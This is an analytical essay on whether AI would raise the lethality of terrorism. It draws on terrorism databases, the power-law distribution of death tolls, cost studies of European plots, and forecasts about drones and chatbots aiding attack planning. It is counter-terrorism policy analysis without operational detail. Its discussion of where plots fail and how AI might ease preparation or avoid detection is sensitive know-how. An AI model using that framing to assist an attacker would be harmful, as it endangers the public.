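# Would AI make terrorist attacks deadlier than vehicle bombs and improvised explosives already do?

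## What existing methods of attack kill

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines terrorism as actual or threatened violence by people who do not act for a state and who hope to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. START is a research consortium at the University of Maryland, and its database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. To be included, an event must be intentional, involve violence or the immediate threat of it, and have a perpetrator below the level of a state. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria: it has a goal beyond profit, it is meant to send a message to an audience wider than the victims, and it falls outside the bounds of legitimate warfare. Damage to property counts as violence, so a fire set in an empty office can be a terrorist attack. Including attacks that kill no one greatly lowers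 the average number of deaths per attack.

The other standard source is the Institute for Economics & Peace's annual index, most recently the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. The Institute, a think tank in Sydney, uses a commercial database called TerrorismTracker. Its definition of terrorism, as Mappr's *Mapped* (2026) summarises it, is much the same, and excludes wars between states and cartel violence with a purely economic motive. Judging whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make terrorism deadlier requires a figure for how deadly it is already, which usually comes from one of these two sources.

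"Deadly" can refer to the number of people killed per attack or the total killed by all attacks in a year. From here on, lethality means the number killed per attack carried out. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In Burkina Faso, deaths from terrorism fell by 45 per cent in 2025, while deaths per attack rose to 14.3.

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb made outside military or industrial production. A vehicle bomb is an explosive device that a car or truck carries to its target. Vehicle ramming means driving into people, without explosives. START classifies vehicle bombs as explosives and puts ramming in a separate weapon category.

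These attacks have three stages. Planning includes choosing a target and a method, gathering information and organising the people involved. Acquisition means getting the weapon, vehicle, materials or money, and building a device if the attack uses one. Execution means bringing the weapon to the target and using it. A technology could help a great deal with one stage without helping with the others.

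### Deaths per attack

The average terrorist attack between 1970 and 2019 killed about two people. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) covers 168,003 events from those years in START's database, all of which met the database's three additional inclusion criteria. The attacks killed 339,435 people, a mean of 2.14 per event with a standard deviation of 10.2. (Dividing the deaths by all the events gives 2.02. The published mean presumably leaves out events with no known death toll.) Attackers used explosives in 48.78 per cent of events and firearms in 26.77 per cent, and together these caused about two thirds of the deaths. They used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 0.2 per cent of events.

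Bombings killed an average of 1.65 people each over the same fifty years, based on the 82,217 bombings and 135,807 deaths in START's database. Suicide bombings made up 6.6 per cent of the attacks but caused 38.5 per cent of the deaths, an average of 9.66 per attack. All other bombings averaged 1.09. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) cites an older count by the political scientist Robert Pape that shows a similar gap, with an average of 13 deaths per suicide attack between 1980 and 2001, against 1 for other attacks.

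The ninefold difference arises partly because a person carrying a bomb, unlike a bomb left in a bag, can walk towards the densest part of a crowd, wait, or switch targets. This is relevant to automation because software might take over steering and timing. But the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to these abilities, because groups that can recruit suicide bombers may also be better organised and better supplied, and may save the method for targets where many people will die. The averages can't separate these causes.

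In rich countries, guns have killed far more people per attack than bombs. Robert Tessler and colleagues studied 2,817 attacks between 2002 and 2016 in the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. According to UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks*, explosives were used in 49 per cent of the attacks and firearms in 9.2 per cent, but firearms caused 566 of the 1,031 deaths. Newshub's *Terror attacks using guns kill more people, study finds* (2017) reports averages of 2.2 deaths per firearm attack and 0.4 per explosives attack.

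The figure of 0.4 is probably low because many bombers in these countries were not trying to kill anyone, or tried and failed, rather than because bombs are weak weapons. START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal than other types* points out that people use arson and explosives against property as well as against people, whereas someone who brings a gun usually means to shoot somebody. In the United States between 1970 and 2014, 40.2 per cent of attacks with firearms killed at least one person, against 4.3 per cent of attacks without them. In other countries the shares were 70.4 and 28.4 per cent.

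The ranking flips if one excludes attacks that hurt nobody and counts the wounded along with the dead. Clauset and his co-authors found an average of 18.9 casualties for explosives and 4.1 for firearms among attacks between 1968 and 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. So the average for a weapon reflects who uses it and why at least as much as what it can do. Predictions about AI-assisted attackers who want mass casualties shouldn't start from 0.4, or even 1.65.

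More recent American data look similar. START's *T2V Weapon Brief*, which covers January 2023 to July 2024, reports that attacks with explosives tended to be non-lethal, while vehicles used as weapons killed 18 people in 45 incidents.

Worldwide, the Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025. Both totals fell steeply from the year before, and deaths were about half their 2015 peak of 10,882. The Institute reports an average of 1.8 deaths per attack, though its totals give 1.9. Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the deaths. Attacks killed an average of 2.2 people in countries at war or in smaller armed conflicts, and 0.9 elsewhere. Western countries had 57 deaths, about half of them in the shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia and the truck ramming in New Orleans.

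The Institute also lists the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025, few of which involved bombs. All twenty were assaults by armed groups on targets such as villages, army posts and places of worship, and some of the attackers used machetes. One assault in Somalia began with a suicide car bomb before the infantry went in. In Burkina Faso, attackers used a drone to watch a barracks before assaulting it. The deadliest attacks of that year depended mainly on having many armed people in a place the state could not defend, although vehicle bombs and IEDs are the natural comparison for a new weapon technology.

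### Why the average misleads

The standard deviation is almost five times the mean, so the mean does not describe a typical attack. Most attacks kill few people or none, and a handful kill hundreds. START's *Firearms in Terrorism* (2015) found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 together caused 90 per cent of all terrorism deaths in the United States between 1970 and 2014. Deaths were also concentrated in 2025, a year without a very large attack. By the Institute's figures, the twenty deadliest attacks that year were less than 1 per cent of the total but killed 1,284 people, 23 per cent of all deaths.

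Deaths per terrorist attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which values far above the average are rare but much more common than they would be for something like human height. Clauset and colleagues examined 9,101 attacks since 1968 that had killed at least one person. The mean was 4.35 deaths and the standard deviation was 31.58. Excluding just the 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, lowers the mean to about 4.05.

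They found that the upper part of the distribution, made up of attacks that kill roughly ten people or more, fits a power law. The frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α), where α is about 2.4. For attacks that kill *at least* x people, the exponent is α − 1, or 1.4, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks about 25 times rarer. This means that about one in 25 attacks that kill at least 10 people kills at least 100, and about one in 630 kills at least 1,000.

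The same researchers show how odd this is by imagining that American heights followed a power law with roughly the real average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average would be accurate, but it wouldn't describe a typical person's height.

A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but infinite variance. If that model is right, the standard deviation of 10.2 for the half-century of attacks depends on which of the largest attacks happened to fall within the period, so a different period could give a very different figure. Average lethality may also change from one year to the next only because one of the years included a massacre.

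Death tolls are also heavy-tailed within each type of weapon, including explosives, firearms and knives, so no method has a characteristic death toll. The conditions that predict where terrorism happens are poor predictors of how many people an attack kills. When Clauset and colleagues refitted a standard model of how often countries suffer attacks to deaths per attack, its highest prediction was below ten.

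Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack the size of 11 September was, given the record of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the New York attack, which left a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, as the largest, with about 500 deaths. They then fitted curves to the death tolls of the largest remaining attacks to estimate q, the chance that any one deadly attack kills 2,749 people or more. The chance of at least one attack that deadly among n attacks is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Their basic power law gives q of about 0.000027, or one in 37,000, which means a 30 per cent chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks.

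Two other heavy-tailed curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fit the data about as well and give lower answers. A variant of the power law gives 35 per cent. The authors settle on a range of 11 to 35 per cent, wide enough that the exact shape of the tail is plainly unknown, but too high to treat 2001 as a freak. They also projected the risk forward over ten years, for different numbers of deadly attacks a year:

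| Curve fitted to the tail | 1968–2007 | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

*Chance of at least one attack that kills 2,749 or more people, from Clauset and Woodard. The three columns on the right are forecasts for 2012–2021.*

"Deadlier" can mean a higher average or more frequent extremes, and the mean alone cannot distinguish between them. If AI had added one death to each of the 2,944 attacks in 2025, the mean would have risen from roughly 1.9 deaths per attack to 2.9. One additional attack on the scale of 11 September would have raised it by about the same amount. In the first case, thousands of ordinary attackers would have become slightly more capable, while in the second nearly all of them would be as capable as before.

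AI would also raise the chance of a catastrophe if it merely made attacks easier to mount, even if no single attack became more lethal. The table shows that deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people held steady at around 8 per cent. Because the distribution of death tolls stayed the same, more attacks meant more with extreme death tolls.

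All of this assumes that attacks behave like independent draws from an unchanging process, but Clauset and Woodard list technology among the things that probably change. Their evidence gives some support, though not conclusive support, to sceptics about new weapons, since the heavy tail kept its general shape through forty years that included the spread of suicide bombing. In the earlier study, however, the explosives data looked different in the decade after 1998 than in the decades before. The researchers suspected that changes in bomb technology might be the reason, but they did not test this.

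### What the databases leave out

START records an attack only once the attackers are "out the door", on their way to carry it out. Reconnaissance and buying supplies don't count, so plots that police break up at those stages never appear. This limits what the data can show about where attacks get difficult, and measuring how often plots are foiled or fail requires other data. Attempts that fail on the day are included, even when a bomb never goes off, and they lower the average death toll.

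The death toll per attack also depends on what counts as one attack. Under START's rules, four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city are four incidents, but in Clauset and Woodard's data the coordinated bombing at Sinjar is one event. Combining such bombings into one attack raises both the average death toll and the tolls of the deadliest attacks in a dataset.

The attack records are also incomplete. A private security agency, the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, collected those for 1970 to 1997, and the 1993 records went missing before START compiled the database. Other collectors took over for attacks from 1998, from 2008 and from around 2012, and START warns that jumps at those dates may partly reflect the changes. The database probably misses attacks where reliable news sources are scarce. START also advises against comparing its figures directly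 with other datasets, a caution that applies to the half-century study's 2.14 and the Index's 1.8 or 1.9. The half-century study counts only acts outside legitimate warfare, so it may exclude attacks like the deadliest in the 2025 Index, which killed 120 soldiers at a military position. Some death tolls are also uncertain, such as the 63 for the Somali assault, which is al-Shabaab's own claim.

Records are weakest for drone attacks. START's codebook has separate entries for letter bombs, landmines, sticky bombs and vehicle bombs, but none for bombs delivered by drone, so researchers have to search the database for them. In *A Counter-Terrorism Medicine Analysis of Drone Attacks*, Barten, Tin and colleagues (2022) found 76 drone attacks up to the end of 2019, all since 2016, with 50 deaths. No attack killed more than six people, and the average was 1.09 deaths per successful attack. They judged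 drones less lethal than traditional explosives, though 1.09 is also the average for bombings without a suicide bomber. Another search of the same database, *Analyzing unmanned aerial vehicle drone attacks*, ran to 2020 and found 173 attacks and 92 deaths. The extra year may account for some of the difference, but the count more than doubled, which suggests that the search method also matters a lot. GDELT Cloud, a service that codes conflict events, puts drones in the same class as aircraft.

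Newer figures are not much more reliable. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports 77 attacks with explosive-laden drones in Colombia in 2024 and 2025, which it says killed 10 people in total. On the same page, it says that one such attack in August 2025 hit a police helicopter and killed 13 officers, more than its total for both years.

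## The argument that the last step is not the hard one

A person can already drive a truck into a crowd or carry a bomb into a market, without any machine to do the steering. Some sceptics conclude that AI has little to add. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The difficulty and cost of an attack lie mostly in planning and acquisition.
2. What AI automates is execution.
3. Existing methods of attack already execute well.
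4. So AI will change the lethality of terrorist attacks very little.

The claims about difficulty and about existing methods describe terrorism as it is, so readers can check them against the record of past plots. The claim about what AI automates is the most likely to go out of date, because the technology is changing. It fits self-driving cars and drones with automatic guidance, which is software that steers a vehicle or drone to its target without a human operator for part or all of the way. It does not fit chatbots well, since a chatbot plays no part in the attack itself but may be useful in the weeks before it.

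"Cost" is ambiguous here too. In 2017 readers argued about it beneath a forum post by Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposed campaigns against autonomous weapons. One side feared that tiny armed drones would become the cheapest form of terrorism. The reply was that you can already kill someone for a quarter, the price of a bullet. Another commenter pointed out that the main cost of killing with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons save. A ramming attack may take very little money, but the driver may lose his life or his freedom, so whether execution is cheap depends on whether one counts that loss.

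### Expected deaths as a product

A simple formula separates the ways in which AI could matter:

expected deaths = attempts × chance that preparation succeeds × chance that execution works × deaths when it works

An attempt begins when someone starts to plan an attack. Preparation covers planning and acquisition, and succeeds if the attacker sets out for the target with a usable weapon. Execution succeeds if the weapon then kills people roughly as the attacker intended. For simplicity, we assume that a failed execution kills nobody.

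Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attacks carried out, which is close to what START counts when it records attackers who are "out the door". Multiplying the last two gives lethality, which doesn't include the chance that preparation succeeds. So the premise that planning and acquisition are the hard part supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that existing methods work well at the execution stage, and on an unstated assumption that AI doesn't change the number of deaths in a successful attack.

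Suppose there are 100 attempts, preparation succeeds in 20 per cent of them, 90 per cent of those are carried out successfully, and each successful attack kills five people. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative.

| Case | Attacks carried out | Total deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable method, execution works 90% of the time | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| The same, with execution perfected | 20 | 100 | 5 |
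| The same as the top row, with twice the attempts | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| The same as the top row, with preparation twice as likely to succeed | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| The same as the top row, with twice the deaths when it works | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| Unreliable method, execution works 25% of the time | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| The unreliable method, with execution perfected | 20 | 100 | 5 |

By making the execution step more reliable, automation can multiply deaths by at most one divided by that step's current success rate. Perfecting a step that already works 90 per cent of the time adds about 11 per cent to deaths, while perfecting one that works 25 per cent of the time quadruples them. The premise that existing methods execute well therefore depends on their success rates, which may be very different for a truck, a homemade bomb and a small drone.

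The fourfold gain applies only to an attacker who had no better option, perhaps because barriers keep trucks away from the target. This qualification favours the sceptics, because AI's effect should be measured by uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do with other available means. In the example, an attacker who could have used the reliable method would have killed 90 people. Perfecting the unreliable method would let that attacker kill ten more, the same 11 per cent increase as before.

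A high success rate may also overstate how well existing methods work, because attackers pick targets they think they can hit. A 90 per cent success rate against open street markets is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a guarded ceremony that nobody has tried to attack. Automation might bring the ceremony within reach while leaving the success rate at 90 per cent, and its effect would then appear as more deaths per successful attack. The four terms aren't independent, so a change in one will often change the others.

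### The case for expecting more deaths

An early statement of the opposite expectation came from a 2017 workshop in Oxford. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that existed as demonstrations or were plausible within five years. They expected AI to let more people carry out a given attack, let them do so more often, and make more targets worth attacking. They reasoned that AI systems are efficient, scalable and easy to diffuse. A system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or making copies lets it do the task many more times. It diffuses easily because attackers can generally get software and research findings much more easily than hardware such as drones.

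None of this contradicts the claim that trucks and bombs already work. Much of the 2018 forecast is about the number of attempts, a term that the sceptical argument leaves out. One route to more attempts is money and skill. Another is willingness. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene or look at the victims, and Brundage and colleagues thought this psychological distance could have a large effect on potential attackers. (They note that even military drone operators, who kill from far away, frequently develop post-traumatic stress because they must still watch their targets. So distance alone hasn't removed the burden, and it is the watching that automation might take away.)

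Fear of dying is a more obvious deterrent. Lin (2014) suggested that criminals and terrorists might use car bombs more often if they no longer had to sacrifice a driver. Ware (2019), in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, makes the same point about autonomous weapons in general, quoting the military analyst P. W. Singer's view that attackers would no longer need to be suicidal to carry out what were once suicide attacks.

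More attempts can raise total deaths while deaths per attack stay the same, as the table shows, or even fall. Suppose driverless vehicles lead to another 100 attempts by people who had been put off by the prospect of dying, and suppose the vehicles work only half the time. If preparation still succeeds in 20 per cent of cases, these people carry out 20 attacks and kill 50 people. Total deaths rise from 90 to 140, but deaths per attack fall from 4.5 to 3.5, so a sceptic who predicted no rise in lethality would be right despite the 50 additional deaths.

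The 2018 forecast is also relevant to how many people a successful attack kills. Brundage and colleagues imagined one person launching many armed drones at once, and pointed out that no team of people could choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm. Automation would then do something human attackers can't, so how well they already steer a truck is the wrong comparison. Ware goes much further, citing the physicist Max Tegmark's scenario of a million small killer drones released from a single truck.

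The film *Slaughterbots*, released in 2017, dramatises much the same idea. Militaries build autonomous micro-drones that kill with a small explosive charge, terrorists quickly get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world (CNAS, 2017). Paul Scharre, who worked at CNAS, a Washington think tank, and co-wrote the 2018 forecast, thought the story implausible. He rejected its assumptions as ranging from questionable to "completely fanciful" (Mind Matters, 2018). They include that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would fail to keep the weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

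Only the point about defences concerns what happens once the drones are in the air. The others are mostly about acquisition and organisation. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who fears these weapons, told Breaking Defense (2019) that the technology for a working prototype existed and that the barrier was mass production. Although the formula does not show it, difficulty in acquiring weapons can also reduce lethality by limiting how many an attacker brings, and therefore how many people a successful attack kills.

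This does not rule out smaller attacks. Breaking Defense adds that no spy agency or international monitoring scheme can stop everyone who tries to make drones in small numbers. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, observed that within a few weeks several non-state groups had launched drone attacks intended to saturate defences. Someone can expect many more drone attacks and still think the film's massacres far-fetched.

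In their discussion of defences, Brundage and colleagues concede that an attacker who wants to use an armed drone must obtain both the drone and its payload, and that developed countries have long had reasonably effective controls on explosive materials. They add that security services already foil many plots when attackers try to buy dangerous goods, and that AI will probably help those services. Making drones easier to steer does not loosen these controls. Ware's answer is that terrorists will get hold of finished autonomous weapons by developing them, buying them or benefiting from leaks. That would remove much of the difficulty, but it is a prediction that arms control will fail. Ware also concludes that the likelihood of a killer-robot attack is low, then calls the threat imminent a few lines later.

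The five years ended in 2023. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), Broekaert and Clarke report that terrorists have not yet used a self-driving car to deliver explosives and that there is no clear evidence that the Islamic State has adopted fully autonomous weapons. This is only limited evidence against the more dramatic scenarios, because Brundage and colleagues offered them as illustrations of what was plausible and made their general forecast conditional on inadequate defences.

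### Does AI only help with the last step?

The premise that AI automates carrying out an attack looks weaker now than it would have when most discussion was about robots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists uses of AI that come almost entirely before the attack, such as reconnaissance, translation, researching targets, planning journeys and drafting documents. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote it, think AI mainly helps by organising existing information and fitting it to the user's needs.

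If that is right, the sceptics' first premise weakens their case. In the example, preparation succeeds only one time in five, so perfect help with preparation could multiply the number of attacks, and the deaths, by up to five. Perfect help with execution could add 11 per cent. The harder preparation is, the more attackers gain from a tool that makes it easier. Anyone who thinks all the difficulty lies in planning and acquisition should therefore worry more about a chatbot that helps with planning than about a self-driving truck.

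Easier preparation by itself raises the number of attacks, not the number of deaths per attack. But planning includes choosing a target and method, and better choices could also make successful attacks deadlier, an effect missing from the argument.

The size of the effect would depend on which part of preparation is the obstacle. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of success combines an 80 per cent chance of completing planning with a 25 per cent chance of completing acquisition. Perfect planning would then raise the number of attacks by only a quarter, because most plots would still fail at acquisition. If the two figures were swapped, perfect planning would multiply attacks by four. The phrase "planning and acquisition" combines a stage that depends largely on information with one that depends on money, materials and people, and AI may be good at the first and nearly useless for much of the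 second.

Information also has limits. Broekaert and Clarke use the terrorism researcher Brian Jackson's distinction between explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Their example is the Islamic State's vehicle bombs in Mosul, which declined in quality towards the end of the battle in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed and written instructions couldn't replace their experience. A chatbot that answers questions may be more useful than a manual and may help a learner recover from mistakes, but it isn't clear how far it can replace years of practice.

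Sceptics can also say that attackers could already find most of this information. Attackers have scouted targets from laptops for years, and the public cases so far show them doing familiar research faster, with little sign of methods they couldn't have found otherwise. I think this is a good reply to the claim that AI gives terrorists new abilities, but a weaker reply to the formula, in which saved time can mean more attempts or better-prepared ones. Broekaert and Clarke cite Jacob Shapiro's *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, which describes how groups must divide their effort between staying hidden and plotting. If chatbots take over routine work and replace conversations that police might intercept, a group can put more effort into attacks. Broekaert and Clarke forecast that this could lead to more successful plots.

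CSIS nevertheless expects only "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Byman and Subrahmanian say that AI helps with planning, but that untrained people frequently fail during execution, through stress, inexperience, poor technique or bad logistics, and AI cannot remove these constraints. The argument above reaches the same sceptical conclusion for a conflicting reason, that AI automates execution but execution was never the problem.

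Together, these two arguments are reassuring only if AI is weak at whatever stage limits the attackers in question. If amateurs often fail at execution, as CSIS claims, and AI automates execution, lethality could rise fourfold, as in the bottom half of the table. If preparation is the obstacle and AI helps with it, as CSIS also claims, the number of attacks could rise several times over. AI could well be weak at the limiting stage, for example if attackers lack nerve or access to materials, but sceptics have to show this for each kind of attack and attacker.

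The limiting stage probably differs between attackers. An experienced group with a supply of recruits may have a success rate near the top of the table, and an amateur acting alone may be much nearer the bottom, which would fit the CSIS expectation that weaker actors gain most. CSIS adds that small gains still matter where lone attackers already pose a serious risk, or where a capable group carries out many attacks. In the formula, a 5 per cent improvement across a thousand attacks adds as much as doubling the effect of fifty.

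### Which technologies terrorists take up

A technology can't make attacks deadlier if terrorists don't use it. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations that work with little money and under constant pressure. A new kind of weapon that fails wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives the authorities more chances to detect the plot. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. These weapons already work well enough that a group would find it hard to justify investing in a complicated AI system instead. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

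Some scholars explain such choices with affordance theory, which comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson. An affordance is something an environment offers an animal or a person. A tree, for example, may offer food, an escape from predators or a place to keep watch. Applied to technology, the theory separates a tool's features from what a particular user can do with it. A delivery truck has an engine and a large load space, but whether it can be used as a weapon depends as much on the attacker as on the truck. Some affordances are hidden until someone discovers them. Others are false, because the tool seems to offer help that it can't deliver. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong answers may be an example.

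On this view, AI should be judged by what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do before, given their skills and circumstances. That varies a good deal by place. In 2025 only 13 per cent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique used the internet, though both countries face severe terrorist threats. History also gives the sceptics some support. Terrorists have quickly adopted new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but they have mostly killed with whatever was cheap and easy to get. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks by "a few key strokes on the computer", but nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

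Two lists of criteria try to say more exactly what makes a technology attractive. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed theirs in 2007, working from situational crime prevention, an approach that studies how to make particular crimes harder to commit. The initials spell MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin's list belongs to what Cronin calls lethal empowerment theory, which also holds that the technologies violent groups adopt tend to come in clusters that reinforce one another. The two lists overlap heavily, and their nineteen items fall into three groups:

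| | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool can do | multi-purpose, removable, reliable | multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| How easily an attacker can get it and use it | undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| What using it achieves | destructive, enjoyable | effective |

Nobody has validated either list empirically. Both plausibly describe weapons that terrorists are known to have used, but that is a much easier test than predicting what they will use next. Neither list weights its items, so we can't tell whether a tool that is cheap and simple but unreliable should rank above one that is reliable but hard to get. The lists also cover adoption rather than deadliness, so a kitchen knife does very well on most of the items even though it usually kills few people.

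By these criteria, a chatbot is cheap, accessible, simple, commercially available and useful for many purposes. It falls short mainly on reliability, on safety if the provider watches for misuse, and on destructiveness, since it does no damage itself. An autonomous weapon would be destructive enough, but an attacker can't easily buy a finished one. If the criteria are any guide at all, they suggest that attackers will use AI for planning well before they use it to automate execution. That is a problem for the argument, because its second premise concerns execution.

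Broekaert and Clarke warn against reading too much into clumsy early attempts. They describe adoption in four phases: flawed experiments, gradual improvement in the commercial product and the tactics, a breakthrough in which effective use rises sharply, and a contest in which terrorists and the authorities adapt to each other. The warning is fair, but it makes the sceptical position hard to test, because any failure could be the first phase of a later success. Some technologies never leave that phase, and the scheme gives no way to recognise them. Broekaert and Clarke's overall judgement of AI is close to that of CSIS. They think it makes the worst scenarios more severe and the likelier ones only moderately more severe, though small gains in efficiency may compound over time.

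The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public, and that researchers rarely see the full investigation of a successful one. Researchers haven't studied planning much either. Tyler Houser and Beidi Dong's review of the literature on AI and terrorism included 28 studies, and only one discussed, in passing, what terrorists gain from easier access to information.

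## What plots cost and where they fail

Planning and acquisition usually take little money but a good deal of time, and for some weapons nearly all unsuccessful plots end at this stage. Whether they are the hard part of an attack therefore depends on whether difficulty is measured by money, time or where plots fail.

### Money

The fullest study of costs comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and press reports to estimate what 40 jihadist cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Half of the plots cost between $1,000 and $10,000, and three quarters cost less than $10,000. (The three quarters include three plots that ended before anyone had spent anything. Without those, and two that Oftedal could not cost, the share is 77 per cent.)

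Only three plots cost more than $20,000: the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people; a series of bombings in France in 1995 and 1996; and a plan to bomb a Christmas market in Strasbourg. The estimates cover travel, training, weapons, transport and rent, but not the plotters' food and lodging. For disrupted plots, they include only spending before the disruption, so finishing the attack would have cost more.

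Even the largest attack, 9/11, was cheap by the standards of a state. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, put its cost at $400,000 to $500,000. According to CBS News, a 2004 United Nations report estimated that al-Qaeda had spent less than $50,000 on each major attack since then.

These figures are rough. The Washington Institute, a think tank that disputes that terrorism is cheap, warns that reliable cost data are scarce. It quotes the UN's figure of $10,000 for the Madrid bombings, less than half of Oftedal's minimum. The usual estimate for the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, is about $15,000, but CBS News notes that two experts who priced the attack left out some of the suspects' travel to Pakistan.

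A low price is also a poor guide to lethality. The cheapest plots in Oftedal's sample involved knives or an axe and cost less than $100, and none killed many people. Even when plots are cheap, attackers cannot always pay. Almost a third of the cells were short of money or had members in financial trouble, and the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 reportedly could not afford a more powerful bomb.

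Cells in Europe also benefit from training camps and propaganda that larger organisations have paid for. Some estimates put the direct cost of attacks at only a tenth of a terrorist organisation's budget, and al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before 2001. People who act alone need much less. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, reports that they get by on small sums from legal sources and petty crime (FATF, 2025). AI could therefore save them very little money.

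### Time, skill and trust

The London bombings took training and months of preparation that their financial cost doesn't reflect. The House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006) calls the planning "deceptively simple" and says the operation did not cost much. But Mohammad Sidique Khan, the oldest of the four bombers, had trained in Pakistan in 2003 and went back with Shehzad Tanweer for about three months in the winter of 2004–05. The group seems to have started planning soon after they returned in February, about five months before the attack. They first bought materials in March, rented a flat in May, made a reconnaissance trip in late June and attacked on the morning of 7 July.

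The $15,000 estimate of the plot's cost leaves out the personal ties and discipline the bombers needed. Khan and Tanweer had become close in early 2003, two years before the planning began. The official account describes personal mentors, and then bonding within a small group, as critical in many British cases of radicalisation. It also credits the bombers with good planning discipline.

According to the account, the bombs required little expertise to make, but skill may still be a serious obstacle, because those bombs worked and others have not. In June 2007 a hospital doctor and an engineer studying for a doctorate tried repeatedly to set off two car bombs in London, and neither exploded. The next day they drove another car into the terminal at Glasgow airport, where it caught fire but did not explode. One of the attackers died of his injuries, and nobody else at the airport was physically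 hurt. The two men failed to make a working bomb even though they were well educated and their plot cost about as much as the London bombings, £7,000 to £8,000 by Oftedal's estimate.

People can acquire skill from an organisation, but contact with one may expose them to the police. In Oftedal's sample, about ten of the 19 cells that financed themselves carried out their plots (53 per cent), compared with about four of the 19 that had outside support (21 per cent). With so few cells, these percentages are uncertain. Oftedal suggests that self-financed cells are harder to detect because no money connects them to known terrorists, but they also tend to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks. The data can't show how much each of these factors matters.

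Nine of the ten cells with support from an international terrorist organisation had a member who had trained or fought abroad. If a chatbot could replace some of that training, it would provide real uplift, because a cell might gain skill without making the contacts that expose it. But looking for information can also expose plotters. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure, and their internet searches led to their detection.

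### How plots end

START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025) gives outcomes for 1,306 crimes between January 2023 and July 2024. The crimes include terrorism, premeditated hate crimes, and attacks on schools and workplaces. START counts a plot as foiled if the police stop it before the attack, and an attack as failed if the weapon malfunctions or the attacker makes an error. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker used the weapon against the target, even if nobody was hurt.

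By that standard, 84.5 per cent of plots with incendiary devices succeeded, compared with 49.2 per cent for knives and other sharp objects, 42.4 per cent for firearms and 26.1 per cent for explosives. Plots that involved several kinds of weapon succeeded 30.5 per cent of the time. Incendiary plots were also the least harmful of these, killing or injuring about one person for every five plots.

The 745 firearms cases show most clearly at what stage plots end. The police foiled 407 of them, and only 22 failed at the moment of attack. This means 95 per cent of the unsuccessful gun plots ended during preparation, while attackers who tried to use a gun succeeded 93 per cent of the time. If those 22 attacks had also succeeded, the number of successful attacks would have risen by 7 per cent, from 316 to 338. For guns, the sceptics are right that plots mostly fail early and that the final step usually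 works.

European figures look similar at first. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in 2025: 22 completed, 20 foiled and three failed. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) counts 34 completed, 19 foiled and five failed attacks in 2024.

| Plots or devices | Number | Stopped by others | Went wrong | Carried out as intended |
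|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms plots, United States, 2023–24 | 745 | 55% | 3% | 42% |
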